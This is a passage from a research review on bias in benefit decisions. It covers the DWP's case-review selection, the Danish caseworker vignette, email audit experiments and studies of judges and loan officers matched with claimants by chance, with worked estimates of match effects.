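A larger British programme, Targeted Case Review, checks claims already in payment. Staff had reviewed about 1.15 million by March 2025. At the time of the audit in October 2025, the DWP was selecting claims by simple rules or at random. In 2024–25, reviewers found 20% of the claims incorrect, compared with 24% in the random sample used for the DWP's national statistics. The lower rate may not mean that the rules did worse than chance, because the national statistics include errors as small as 10p, while reviewers in the programme look for larger ones.

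The DWP has since begun testing a machine learning model to choose claims for review, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department told the publication that its staff would always make the decisions. The article does not mention whether staff will know why a claim was selected, and the safeguards the DWP published in 2025 cover only the advances model.

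There is strong pressure to find overpayments, which made up 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The DWP judges the review programme mainly by the money it saves. A reviewer who knows that a model has rated a claim as suspicious may search harder and therefore find more errors, which would make the model look better than it is. The DWP could avoid this by mixing the claims the model chose with randomly chosen ones and not telling reviewers which are which.

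Mistakes in selection also matter more here than with advances, because claimants who don't send in evidence within two weeks can have their payments suspended, even if there was nothing wrong with the claim.

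## Experiments on how officials treat different groups

Researchers can measure how much officials discriminate by creating matched cases that differ only in the name on an application or email. Esmark and Liengaard (2022) did this with caseworkers in Danish job centres in *Does Ethnicity Affect Allocation of Unemployment-Related Benefits to Job Center Clients?* They also asked about the caseworkers' background, which makes their experiment the closest direct test of affinity bias in benefit decisions. Caseworkers from the ethnic majority favoured a client with a Danish name by 9 percentage points, while minority caseworkers did not clearly favour a minority client.

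### Jesper and Ahmed

The caseworkers had to decide whether to grant rehabilitation, a Danish scheme for people whose capacity for work is temporarily reduced. It normally lasts up to five years and combines monthly payments with internships, wage supplements or help with education. The vignette described a man with a moderate medical condition who wanted to train as a pedagogical assistant. He was named Jesper for some caseworkers and Ahmed for the others. All other details, including his family situation, work history and military service, were the same. Esmark and Liengaard wrote the case so that he would probably qualify but a caseworker could still refuse.

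The survey went to 5,338 of Denmark's roughly 35,000 caseworkers, and 1,434 completed it. Ethnic-majority caseworkers approved rehabilitation for Jesper 9 percentage points more often than for Ahmed. If about 700 of these caseworkers saw each name, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 14 points. The 9-point gap counts caseworkers who only "largely" agreed that the client should get rehabilitation as approving it. On a stricter count, the approval rates were 40% for Jesper and 33% for Ahmed. Ethnic-majority caseworkers were also 5 percentage points more likely to say that Jesper deserved help from the municipality.

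Minority caseworkers approved both men more often than majority caseworkers did. Those with roots in any non-Western country approved Jesper more often than Ahmed, while the smaller group with roots in a Muslim-majority country approved the two about equally often. On the looser question of who deserved help, this second group favoured Ahmed by 76% to 63%. None of the gaps among minority caseworkers was statistically significant.

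### How much of the gap was affinity

Esmark and Liengaard interpret the 9-point gap as favouritism by majority caseworkers toward their own group. But some of it could be stereotype bias, which minority caseworkers may share. If the match effect widens the gap in favour of the majority client among majority caseworkers and narrows it by the same amount among minority caseworkers, it equals half the difference between the two groups' gaps, and stereotype bias equals their average. The gap was 9 points among majority caseworkers and about zero among Muslim ones, so each effect is about 4.5 points. The match effect is smaller when all non-Western caseworkers are included, because they also leaned toward Jesper. It is larger, at 9 points, for the question about deserving help, because the two groups leaned in opposite directions.

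The Muslim caseworkers are probably a better comparison than the non-Western group, because that group includes people whose families came from South America or East Asia and who may feel no particular kinship with a man called Ahmed.

All these estimates are very imprecise. The researchers aimed for at least 30 minority caseworkers per name. Even with 30 Muslim caseworkers per name, the margin of error on the match effect would be about 9 points either way for rehabilitation and 12 for deserving help. An experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a match effect in rehabilitation decisions only if the effect were about 13 points or more.

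To detect a 4.5-point difference equally reliably, the researchers would need about 500 minority caseworkers for each name. A survey in Denmark may not get enough responses. If people of non-Western origin make up the same share of caseworkers as of the population (8.6%), there are about 3,000 of them, and about 800 would answer at this survey's response rate of 27%.

High approval rates may also have hidden favouritism among minority caseworkers. An odds ratio of 1.5 in Jesper's favour would raise an approval rate of 70% to 78%, but one of 88% only to 92%. Minority caseworkers could therefore have favoured Jesper as strongly as their colleagues did and still shown a smaller gap in percentage points.

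Esmark and Liengaard suggest another reason why minority caseworkers were generous to Jesper: refusing a client from another group may be riskier for them than for majority caseworkers. A minority caseworker who turns down a Danish client could expect to be accused of bias. This explanation is plausible but untested, and minority caseworkers may instead be more lenient with everyone.

### Sanctions and foreign applicants

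Other experiments have found bias in decisions to penalise claimants. Mogens Jin Pedersen, Justin Stritch and Frederik Thuesen reported in 2018 that Danish caseworkers were more likely to recommend a sanction (a benefit cut for breaking the rules) when the client had a Middle Eastern name rather than a Danish one.

In the United States, Sanford Schram and colleagues gave welfare case managers invented cases in 2009 and found that an earlier sanction made the case managers more likely to recommend a new one if the client was Black, but not if she was white. Administrative records showed a similar pattern. This resembles selective adherence, except that the case managers were responding to an entry in the file rather than a risk score. A caseworker who sees a previous sanction as proof of a bad attitude in one client and as bad luck in another discriminates even if the record is accurate.

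In a German experiment from 2020, *Differential discrimination against mobile EU citizens*, members of the public and 779 public administrators handled invented applications from EU citizens, including one for the basic benefit for long-term unemployed people. Respondents preferred Dutch applicants to Romanians, and fluent German speakers to people with broken German. The first preference looks like the result of a stereotype about Romanians, although some respondents may have felt that the Dutch were more like themselves. Favouritism toward fellow Germans can't explain it, because neither group is German.

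### When officials know they are in a study

Social desirability may make vignettes understate bias, because caseworkers know that they must not discriminate and a survey about a client called Ahmed may remind them. Suppose the true gap is $g$, but a share $h$ of caseworkers guess the purpose and answer with a different gap, $k$. The survey then measures

$$V = (1-h)g + hk$$

If a fifth of the Danish majority caseworkers guessed the experiment's purpose and answered as though the name made no difference, a measured gap of 9 points would mean a true gap of about 11. If that fifth instead overcorrected and favoured Ahmed by 5 points, the true gap would be 12.5.

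Researchers can make an experiment's purpose harder to guess by showing each person only one name, as Esmark and Liengaard did. They can also use a conjoint experiment, which varies several details at once, such as the applicant's job, age, nationality and language skills, so that ethnicity does not stand out. But other parts of a study can still reveal its purpose. In *Priming and Prejudice*, Rueß, Schneider and Vogler (2024) used a conjoint experiment with staff of German unemployment offices to test whether a news story about welfare fraud by ethnic minorities leads to discrimination. They observed some discrimination, but the story was also a fairly strong hint about the study's purpose.

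Vignettes can also exaggerate bias because they leave out details that a real file might contain, such as medical reports and notes from several meetings. The more a caseworker knows about someone, the less that person's name should matter. A real refusal may also need a justification that stands up on appeal, whereas respondents in the Danish survey could refuse Ahmed with one click.

Social desirability also complicates one of the more hopeful Danish results. Using a statistical model, Esmark and Liengaard estimate that majority caseworkers who thought discrimination in their municipality very unlikely approved Jesper 82% of the time and Ahmed 67%. Among those who thought it very likely, the rates were 78% for Jesper and 85% for Ahmed. The researchers conclude that teaching majority caseworkers about discrimination could help minority clients. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned,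 and caseworkers who say that discrimination exists may already have been fairer, or may be the most anxious to look fair in a survey. Training a random half of caseworkers and comparing their real decisions with those of the rest would test whether the teaching helps.

Majority caseworkers who felt little empathy for the client treated the two men almost equally, with a difference of about 3 points. Those who felt more empathy approved both men more often, but the increase was much larger for Jesper. Making caseworkers more compassionate might therefore help everyone and still widen the gap, although the client's name probably influenced how much empathy caseworkers felt.

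### Emails to public offices

Audit experiments avoid social desirability bias because officials don't know they are being tested. For *Roma and Bureaucrats*, Mikula and Montag (2023) emailed 457 officials who process applications for unemployment benefit in Czech job centres. Each official received three emails in late 2019, written as if from men who had lost their jobs and wanted to know how to get the benefit. Some of the men had typical Czech names, and others had names common among Roma, the country's largest ethnic minority. The researchers also varied how well the emails were written, copying mistakes from drafts by Salvation Army clients.

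Officials answered 60% of emails from senders with Czech names and 53% from senders with Roma names. The first two emails to each official were equally well written, but one had a Czech sender and the other a Roma sender. For this pair, 79 officials answered only the Czech sender, 44 answered only the Roma sender, and 334 answered both or neither. The gap in response rates was 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 12.

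Bad writing lowered the reply rate more than a Roma name did. Officials answered 64% of the well-written emails and 48% of the badly written ones, and a well-written email from a Roma sender was more likely to get a reply than a badly written one from a Czech sender. Czech senders' reply rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than Roma senders' for well-written emails and 4.4 points higher for badly written ones, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The true gap may be larger, because only about 70% of people in a test recognised the two names as Roma.

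Mikula and Montag attribute the gap to ethnic hostility. They reject the alternative explanation that officials assumed Roma were less educated and would take more of their time. Roma face greater obstacles to education, they argue, so one who writes as well as a Czech should seem more able. But this argument requires officials to treat the writing as a reliable measure of education. An official who thinks that one good email proves little, or that a friend may have helped, would still expect a Roma sender to be less educated than a Czech one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of unequal treatment than of the motive behind it.

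In an April 2019 survey that the researchers cite, 58% of Czech respondents said that Roma had better opportunities than others when dealing with public administration.

*Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2017) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers emailed 19,079 US school districts, libraries, sheriffs and other local offices with simple questions, such as when they open or which documents a parent needs to enrol a child. Offices answered 71.7% of emails from senders with distinctively white names and 68.0% from senders with distinctively Black names. The gap was largest among sheriffs, at 7.4 percentage points.

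The researchers found no sign of a gap at job centres, the offices most relevant to benefits. But they sent only 731 emails there, and the result is compatible with anything from about 5 points against Black senders to 7 in their favour, so job centres could easily have the average American gap. The recipients were also representatives for veterans rather than officials who decide benefit claims.

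### Differences in the replies themselves

Counting replies can miss discrimination. Hemker and Rink (2017), in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, contacted German welfare offices and found no detectable difference in reply rates, but people with foreign names got significantly worse answers. The Local reported that the researchers sent 408 emails with German, Turkish and Romanian names asking which documents an application for basic unemployment benefit required. Someone who is not told about every required document may submit an incomplete claim or give up. The difference in answer quality seemed larger in offices run by local governments than in those run by the national employment agency, but local offices may differ in other ways too.

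Hermes, Lergetporer and colleagues wrote to more than 18,000 German childcare centres for *Discrimination in Universal Social Programs?* (2023). Parents with names suggesting a migrant background received fewer and less helpful replies.

| Experiment | Who received the emails | Gap in reply rates | Quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikula and Montag | Czech job-centre officials | 7 points | No clear ethnic difference in length, speed or greeting by name |
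| Giulietti and colleagues | American local offices | 3.7 points | Less cordial to Black senders |
| Hemker and Rink | German welfare offices | None detected | Worse for foreign names |
| Hermes and colleagues | German childcare centres | 4.4 points | Less helpful to migrant names |

Comparing the quality of replies can be misleading when reply rates differ. Suppose 60 of 100 officials send a full answer to anyone, and another 10 send Czechs a curt answer but ignore Roma. Every reply to Roma would then be full, while one in seven replies to Czechs would be curt. Judging by the replies alone, officials would seem to treat Roma better. The Czech result on reply quality is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems.

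A better measure is the share of all emails that got a cordial reply. In the American experiment, a reply counted as cordial if it addressed the sender by name or used a word such as "Dear" or "Thank". By that definition, 73.5% of replies to white senders and 67.9% of replies to Black senders were cordial. Combined with the reply rates, these figures mean that 53% of all white senders and 46% of all Black senders got a cordial reply, a gap of 6.5 points before rounding.

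Not every audit has found a gap. Mikula and Montag describe Einstein and Glick's study of American housing officials, which found no discrimination against Black people and only limited evidence of discrimination against Hispanics, mainly in the tone of replies. Two Swedish studies of how municipalities treated Muslims found differences in quality but not in reply rates. Mikula and Montag also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Mia Costa, but for research on American election officials and state politicians. Their reasons for answering an email may be quite different from a caseworker's, since a politician may want the sender's vote.

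### Whether officials favour senders of their own race

Most audits do not record the official's group, but they can still limit how large affinity bias might be. If a share $q$ of officials belong to the majority, the average gap against minority senders is

$$G = q(s+m)+(1-q)(s-m) = s+(2q-1)m$$

In the Czech experiment, the gap $G$ was 7 points. If we assume that 95% of the officials were ethnic Czechs, then $s + 0.9m = 7$, where $s$ is stereotype bias and $m$ is the match effect. The gap could be entirely stereotype bias, with $m$ at zero, or entirely affinity bias, with $m$ at about 8 points. The match effect could be larger than that only if the gap in the sample was too small by chance, or if officials of both groups, taken together, were biased in favour of Roma.

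Giulietti and colleagues also estimated the race of the people they had written to, first by using the share of workers in each county who were Black. The racial gap in reply rates was about 5 percentage points where almost no workers were Black, and it shrank by about 2 points for every 10-point increase in the share of Black workers. In the 20% of counties with the highest share, the two reply rates were indistinguishable.

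Offices in counties with more Black workers answered fewer emails from both Black and white senders. The gap between the two groups closed because the reply rate for white senders fell faster. These counties may have had busier or poorer offices, and their officials may have been more used to Black names. A comparison between counties cannot show which officials were responsible, so it does not establish that Black officials answered Black senders more readily.

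The second method was to guess each official's race from their surname. The gap was 6 points against Black senders among the 1% of officials whose surnames most strongly suggested they were white, and 6 points in favour of Black senders among the 1% whose surnames most strongly suggested they were Black. That is a match effect of 6 points by the calculation used for the Danish caseworkers.

The match effect is only weak evidence of affinity bias, because with about 330 emails in each group, its margin of error is about 7 points either way. Only about half the people with some of the surnames in the second group are Black, so the method may also understate the effect. Nobody knows who read the emails, since a deputy or an assistant may answer a sheriff's mail. The difference mostly disappeared with broader groups of surnames, which included more people but made their race less certain.

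The researchers also tried to rule out assumptions about social class as an explanation for the racial gap. In a second round of emails, each sender's signature identified him as a real estate agent, a middle-class job. The gap stayed at 3.7 points. Either assumptions about class explained little of it, or officials did not read the signature.

### From a missing reply to a lost benefit

The officials who ignored emails from Roma senders were not refusing claims for unemployment benefit, and they had no discretion to reject the senders once they applied. Czech law determines who gets the benefit, and anyone who has paid contributions for at least 12 of the previous 24 months qualifies after registering as unemployed.

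People who get no answer may apply late or never apply. If one in ten people who received no reply gave up, a 7-point gap in replies would become a 0.7-point gap in the share who claim. The true fraction is unknown, and it is probably higher for people who don't know their rights or have nobody else to ask. Small differences in information can affect whether people claim. In research by Bhargava and Manoli, cited by Giulietti and colleagues, a second notice from the American tax authority, sent only months after the first, led many more people to claim a tax credit.

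Officials may also behave differently when answering an email than when deciding a claim. According to Mikula and Montag, Czech job centres did not register these enquiries centrally or set deadlines for answering them, and an official who ignored one faced no obvious consequences. A refusal of benefit normally leaves a record that the claimant can challenge. That should discourage open favouritism, but it may do less to stop a caseworker from phoning one claimant for a missing payslip and rejecting another for the same omission.

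## Studies of reviewers and claimants matched by chance

When an office assigns cases to reviewers at random, researchers can measure favouritism in real decisions without inventing claimants or sending fake emails. In such studies, the effect of having a reviewer similar to the claimant ranges from about zero among Indian criminal judges to perhaps 10 percentage points among Israeli judges during a violent conflict. The closest evidence from a welfare system comes from Switzerland, where jobseekers whose caseworkers resembled them in several ways were about 3 percentage points more likely to be in work. However, the assignment was only partly random, and caseworkers do not decide who gets a job.

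### What chance allocation removes

The match effect is half of a double difference: how much better group A does with A reviewers than with B reviewers, plus how much better group B does with B reviewers than with A reviewers. It is accurate only if both sets of reviewers receive comparable cases. Let $x(r,c)$ be the average strength of the cases from group $c$ that reach reviewers from group $r$, measured in percentage points of approval. If the true match effect is $a$, the formula gives

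$$m = a + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[x(A,A) - x(B,A) + x(B,B) - x(A,B)\right]$$

If chance decides who reviews what, both sets of reviewers receive equally strong cases from each group on average, so the bracket is zero and $m$ equals $a$. If the group B claims that B reviewers receive are instead 6 points less likely to succeed than the group B claims that A reviewers receive, a true match effect of 3 points will look like zero.

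Assigning cases by chance doesn't show why a match matters. In an example from Ash, whose study of Indian judges comes later in this section, female defendants tend to have children and female judges tend to be lenient toward parents. Women would then do better with female judges even if no judge cared about gender. The estimated effect of a match would still predict how women would fare if courts appointed more female judges, but it would be hard to justify calling it affinity bias.

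### Swiss jobseekers and similar caseworkers

Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2010), in *A Caseworker Like Me*, linked Swiss unemployment records to a survey of caseworkers. Their main sample was 38,620 Swiss people who registered as unemployed in 2003, spoke the main language of their canton and had a Swiss caseworker. They counted a caseworker as similar to a jobseeker if the two had the same gender and the same level of education (out of four) and were within four years of each other in age.

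The published article puts the effect on employment at about 3 percentage points. An earlier version, *A Caseworker Like Me* (2008), put it at about 4 points and reported these results for different definitions of similarity:

| Traits in common | Jobseekers with a similar caseworker | Estimated effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| **Gender, age and education** | 1,455 | About 4 points |
| **Age and education** | 2,501 | 2–3 points |
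| **Gender and education** | 7,541 | 2 points |
| **Gender and age** | 4,558 | Close to zero |
| **Gender only** | 22,670 | Close to zero |
| **Age only** | 7,815 | Close to zero |
| **Education only** | 12,842 | Close to zero |

(The "only" rows include everyone who shared that trait, whether or not they shared others.)

Behncke and her co-authors conclude that people need several things in common before they identify with each other. That is plausible, but the estimates are hard to reconcile. If sharing an education level made no difference on average, while sharing both education and gender added 2 points, then jobseekers who had the same education as a caseworker of the other gender must have done about 2 points worse than people with nothing in common with theirs, which shared identity doesn't explain. Chance may have exaggerated the pattern, or the effect described as "close to zero"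 may be a small benefit from sharing education.

When asked how clients were allocated to them, 55% of caseworkers mentioned the client's occupation, 50% the industry and 43% caseload, while only 24% said allocation was random. Because allocation was not random, the researchers used statistical matching, which compares each jobseeker who had a similar caseworker with jobseekers who had similar records but a dissimilar caseworker. This removes recorded differences, such as age and previous industry, but not differences that only the office manager knew about.

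Much of the effect depends on getting the adjustment right. In the raw figures, people with similar caseworkers were only about 2 percentage points more likely to be in work after the first year, half the adjusted estimate in the 2008 version. Adjusting upwards makes sense because they were also five years older on average (41 against 36), which normally makes it harder to find a job.

Some evidence suggests that hidden selection was not a serious problem. Characteristics of the jobseeker, the caseworker and the local labour market barely predicted who got a similar caseworker. The researchers also found similar effects among clients of caseworkers who mentioned only chance, the alphabet, caseload or region as the basis for assigning clients. However, only 319 people in this subsample had a similar caseworker. By a rough calculation, sampling error alone is more than 5 points either way,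 so the subsample is too small to distinguish an effect of 4 points from none.

The researchers also did not calculate a double difference. Caseworkers similar to their clients were on average six years younger than the others, and 76% of them had an apprenticeship or comparable education, compared with 31% of the others. If these caseworkers were better with all clients, their clients would do well even if similarity had no benefit. Behncke and her co-authors checked the effects of the caseworker's age, gender and education separately and found nothing significant, which makes this explanation less likely.

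The effect, if real, could have causes other than favouritism. A caseworker may work harder for a client who is like him, but the client may also speak more openly to him, trust his advice and search harder for work, and he may know better which vacancies suit her. None of this would help someone whose claim depends on whether her savings are below a limit.

### Offices that allot jobseekers by date of birth

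Danish job centres assign some jobseekers to caseworkers by the day of the month they were born. People born on different days should be alike on average, so this is nearly as good as random assignment. The Danish project *Inequalities in Individual Interactions between Caseworkers and Unemployed Clients* uses this practice to test whether sharing a caseworker's gender or ethnicity affects the service jobseekers receive and how they fare in the labour market. It draws on registers of all unemployed clients in Denmark. The project description gives the design but no results.

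Other countries have similar routines. *What makes a good caseworker?* (Cederlöf, Söderström and Vikström, 2021) uses the allocation of jobseekers by date of birth in many Swedish offices to study what makes a caseworker productive. *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?* (Ziegler, 2025) uses allocation by month of birth in some Austrian offices to measure caseworkers' performance. Researchers could estimate match effects from the same routines if they also knew which groups the caseworkers and jobseekers belonged to.

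Studies that rely on chance matching would need a great many cases. Suppose a tenth of jobseekers and a tenth of caseworkers belong to a minority, and half of all jobseekers find work. Among 100,000 jobseekers, only about 1,000 would be minority clients with a minority caseworker. The margin of error on the match effect would be about 1.7 points, and larger if caseworkers within each group differ a lot. National registers can supply enough cases, unlike the records of a single municipality.

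### Judges in Israel and India

Much of the research on reviewers matched with claimants by chance comes from courts. In *Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism* (2011), Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman studied Israeli small claims courts in 2000–2004, a period of intense violence between Israelis and Palestinians. Cases were assigned to Arab or Jewish judges effectively at random. Both groups of judges favoured litigants of their own ethnicity, despite the courts' strong norm against discrimination.

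The effect in the Israeli study was very large. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) describes one of its own higher estimates, about 2 points, as an order of magnitude smaller, which would put the Israeli figure near 20. In both studies, the key regression coefficient is the whole double difference. The match effect as defined here is half of that, which would be about 10 points in the Israeli study.

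The bias in the Israeli courts was stronger where there had been more terrorism nearby in the preceding year. Shayo and Zussman took this as support for the theory that people favour their own group more when reminded of it. But the attacks were not random, so places with more of them may have differed in other ways.

In *Conflict and the persistence of ethnic bias*, Shayo and Zussman (2017) compared the conflict years with 2007–2010, when there was much less violence, and found no evidence that judges' ethnic bias had generally declined. It was still greater in places that had suffered more violence earlier, and the judges' personal exposure to violence did not seem to explain its persistence. If attacks had only made judges more aware of ethnicity for a while, the bias should have faded, so something more lasting may have changed in the affected areas.

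Ash and colleagues found that judges showed almost no favouritism towards defendants of their own gender or religion in over 5 million Indian criminal cases from 2010–2018. The police station and the charge determine the courtroom, and judges rotate through the courtrooms, so neither side can easily choose a judge. Women were no more likely than men to get a female judge, and Muslims were no more likely than others to get a Muslim one, as one would expect if the allocation was fair. The records did not include gender or religion, so the researchers trained a program to infer them from names. It was right about 97% of the time in a manual check.

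Male judges acquitted women 0.8 percentage points less often than female judges did, and men 0.6 points less often. Female judges were thus slightly more lenient to both sexes, and the difference between the two gaps was close to zero. Someone who looked only at female defendants might wrongly conclude that female judges favoured women.

For both gender and religion, Ash and colleagues could rule out a double difference above 0.6 points, or a match effect above 0.3. These limits may understate favouritism somewhat, because the records clearly showed a good or bad result for the defendant in only 27% of closed cases. The researchers counted unclear outcomes as "not acquitted", which dilutes any effect on acquittals. When they dropped these cases, a few results slightly suggested favouritism, but no estimate of the double difference exceeded 0.5 points.

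Caste is harder to infer from a name, so the researchers tested whether judges favoured defendants with their own surname. They found no effect for common names like Kumar or Singh, which people of many castes use. For rare surnames, sharing one with the judge raised the chance of acquittal by about 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This figure already compares defendants who share the judge's name with those who don't, so it doesn't need halving. Some of these judges and defendants may have been relatives, and favouring relatives is a different problem from caste bias. The effect also reaches few people, because a defendant with a rare surname seldom meets a judge with the same one.

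A match effect of zero does not show that Indian courts treat Muslims or women fairly, because it does not rule out stereotype bias. The police could also bring weaker cases against one group before any judge is involved.

### Why small early studies may exaggerate

Ash and colleagues report that earlier studies with similar designs routinely found effects of 5 to 20 points. Some of the difference may be real, but researchers are more likely to publish, and journals to accept, a study that finds an effect. This matters most when samples are small, because a small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large.

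Suppose the true effect is 2 points and every study has a standard error of 3 points. An estimate then has to be at least 5.9 points to be significant. About one study in ten would reach that threshold by chance, and their estimates would average about 7.3 points. If journals published only these studies, readers would see several independent studies with similar estimates, averaging more than three times the true effect.

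To test for this, Ash and colleagues collected nine earlier studies of judges, juries and prosecutors. The less precise ones tended to report larger effects, and many were only just significant. The team estimated that a study with a positive but insignificant result was only 3% as likely to be published as one with a significant positive result. Correcting for this reduced the average effect from 0.24 to 0.046 standard deviations. For an outcome as common as acquittal in the Indian data (about 18%), that is a drop from about 9 percentage points to about 2. Where a study reports the double difference, the match effect is half that size.

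Two of the nine studies show that results other than own-group favouritism also get published. Lim and colleagues examined about 250,000 Texas cases and found no favouritism by gender and only marginal effects by race. Depew and colleagues found that judges in Louisiana's juvenile courts were harsher toward young people of their own group.

Nine studies are few for such a correction, which also assumes that small studies would find the same effects as large ones if researchers published every result. Researchers may have first studied places where they expected strong bias, such as Israel during a conflict, and small samples may have been enough to detect it there. So the corrected average doesn't show that the Israeli result is wrong, but it does suggest that one shouldn't expect to find the average published effect in an ordinary office. Since releasing their paper, Ash and colleagues have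 heard from more than one researcher who gave up a similar project after early results showed no effect.

### When a reviewer knows more about their own group

A reviewer may treat people similar to him better because he likes them or because he understands them better. In *Cultural proximity and loan outcomes*, Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016) tried to separate these explanations using data on almost three million borrowers from a state-owned Indian bank. The bank regularly moved its branch managers, so the researchers could see how lending to Muslim borrowers, for example, changed when a Muslim manager replaced a Hindu one. They compared this with lending to other groups at the same branch and to the same group elsewhere in the district. They counted Hindus as belonging to the same group if they shared an official caste category.

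Borrowers received 6.5% more in new loans when the officer belonged to their group, and the number of new borrowers rose by 5.7%. Borrowers with an officer from their own group were also 0.6 percentage points less likely to be late with repayments, compared with an average late-repayment rate of 8.6%. If officers were simply lowering their standards for their own group, more of the extra loans should have gone bad.

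Borrowers from the officer's own group still repaid better after the officer had left. This is evidence against the possibility that the officer had only made repayment look better by giving struggling borrowers new loans to pay off old ones, since a successor from another group would have had no reason to continue this. Loan sizes also varied more within the officer's own group, which is consistent with the officer knowing more about those borrowers. An officer who can't tell reliable borrowers from risky ones may lend them the same amount, while one who can will lend a lot to the reliable ones and little to the risky ones.

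Fisman and colleagues consider better information the easiest explanation, but do not rule out every kind of favouritism. An officer who knew his own group much better could be too generous to some of its members and still have fewer bad loans overall.

In a benefit office the two explanations could produce the same match effect. Here are invented results for 1,000 claims from one group, of which 600 are valid:

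| Reviewers | Claims approved | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From another group** | 520 | 100 | 20 |
| **From the same group, showing favouritism** | 560 | 80 | 40 |
| **From the same group, with better information** | 560 | 50 | 10 |

Claimants do 4 points better with a reviewer from their own group whether the cause is favouritism or better information. Favouritism doubles the number of invalid awards, while better information halves it. An agency could tell which is the cause by rechecking a random sample of awards and refusals, as long as the people rechecking do not have the same blind spots. If the cause is information, training reviewers to be impartial will not help much, but interpreters, clearer forms or a phone call about a missing document might.

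Either kind of match effect can distort records that other people later use. Members of a minority seldom meet an officer from their own group, so on average they get less favourable treatment and build up worse repayment histories. Fisman and colleagues point out that a credit-scoring model that ignores who the officer was will rate them as riskier, even if they are just as reliable. A fraud model trained on caseworkers' past decisions could make the same mistake.

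### Why some reviewers favour their own group more

Reviewers can favour their own group only if they have some discretion. Asylum and immigration judges appear to have a great deal, since *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, reports extreme variation among them despite random assignment. This variation does not show a match effect, because some judges may simply be stricter with everyone. Indian judges also decide without juries but hardly favoured their own group, which suggests that discretion alone is not enough. Esmark and Liengaard likewise treat discretion as necessary but not sufficient for favouritism, and add that the reviewer must also think the group matters to the decision.

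The evidence on this second condition is mixed. Ash and colleagues looked for favouritism in situations that should remind judges of gender or religion. They found none when the victim and the defendant belonged to different groups, and none in crimes against women. During Ramadan, the double difference by religion was 1.9 points larger than at other times, but the p-value was .09, and a value that low is not surprising when researchers run several such tests. The abstract of the published version, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (2025), mentions the effect of rare names but not that of Ramadan.

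Results may depend more on how narrowly the group is defined. Sharing a religion with an Indian judge made no difference, but sharing a rare surname did. In Switzerland, jobseekers likewise gained most from a caseworker who resembled them in gender, age and education together. Ash and colleagues suggest that judges and defendants often differ so much in class and education that sharing a religion has little effect. Caseworkers are probably closer to their clients in these respects than judges are to defendants, though how much closer depends on the office.

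Reviewers also differ in what they stand to gain. A loan officer benefits from finding borrowers who repay, and an election official may want one side to win. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Neggers in which randomly assigning a minority election worker to an Indian polling station had a large effect on the minority's vote count there. A judge gains little by convicting someone from another group, and a teacher gains little by giving a low mark. Hanna and Linden found no evidence that Indian teachers marked down pupils from other castes. Most benefit caseworkers also gain little from refusing a claim, unless they have a limited number of places or a budget to share out.

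The effect of high stakes is less clear. A criminal conviction matters more than most small claims, yet the favouritism was in the small claims courts. Judges may take more care when someone could go to prison, or the conflict in Israel may explain the whole difference. Comparing two countries can't show which explanation is right.

None of these studies varied oversight at random, so they don't show how much it helps. Israeli judges favoured their own group despite the norm against discrimination, so a norm alone is not enough to prevent bias. Danish job centres operate under extensive national supervision, yet caseworkers from the majority group still favoured Jesper over Ahmed in a survey. But Esmark and Liengaard describe a system that closely monitors whether clients return to work, and a caseworker could meet that target every month while treating the two men differently.

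## How large affinity bias in benefit decisions could plausibly be

In a routine benefit claim, where fixed rules settle most of the decision, sharing a group with the reviewer probably raises a claimant's chance of approval by about half a percentage point. For decisions that leave more to the official, such as hardship payments and sanctions, a central guess is 2 points, and 6 is possible. These figures are judgments, because researchers have not yet measured this effect in real benefit decisions. Studies of related decisions have found effects from about zero to about 10 points.

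### The estimates side by side

| Setting | Decision or outcome | Base rate | Effect in points (95% interval) | Kind of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Danish caseworkers, both groups** | Grant rehabilitation (invented case) | About 75% | 4.5 (−5 to 14) | Affinity |
| **Danish caseworkers, majority only** | Grant rehabilitation (invented case) | About 75% | 9 (4 to 14) | Both |
| **Swiss employment offices** | Jobseeker in work | – | 3 (0 to 6) | Affinity or better communication |
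| **Swedish employment offices** | Job within 180 days | – | 0.8 | Shared industry background |
| **German and Italian professionals** | Choose one of two applicants | 50% | 7 (3 to 11) | Affinity (nationality) |
| **American local offices** | Answer an email | About 70% | 6 (−1 to 13) | Affinity |
| **Czech job centres** | Answer an email | 60% | 7.7 (3 to 12) | Both |
| **Indian criminal courts** | Acquit | 18% | About 0 (at most 0.3) | Affinity |
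| **Israeli small claims courts** | Decide for the litigant | – | About 10 | Affinity |
| **Dutch citizens** | Dismiss a teacher (invented case) | 8.6% | 3.7 (−0.5 to 8) | Both |
| **Dutch civil servants** | Dismiss a teacher (invented case) | 8.3% | −3.3 (−6 to −0.5) | Both |

Most of the intervals are rough calculations from sample sizes. "Both" marks figures that combine affinity bias with stereotype bias because all or nearly all the reviewers came from the majority.

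The Danish vignette is closest to a benefit decision. Real caseworkers judged a claim that could have gone either way, and the researchers knew which group the caseworkers belonged to. But its estimate of 4.5 points depends on a small number of Muslim caseworkers and is compatible with no effect.

Esmark and Liengaard tested the theory of representative bureaucracy, which predicts that officials will give more to people from their own social group and assumes that majority and minority officials do this equally. Two of their results suggest that minority officials do it less. Minority caseworkers felt no significantly greater empathy for Ahmed than for Jesper, and only about 15% of non-Western caseworkers saw themselves as representatives of minorities, hardly more than the 10% of Danish caseworkers who did. Some caseworkers thought that such a role conflicted with professional standards,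 so a few may have hidden it, but the low figure fits the weak favouritism in minority caseworkers' decisions.

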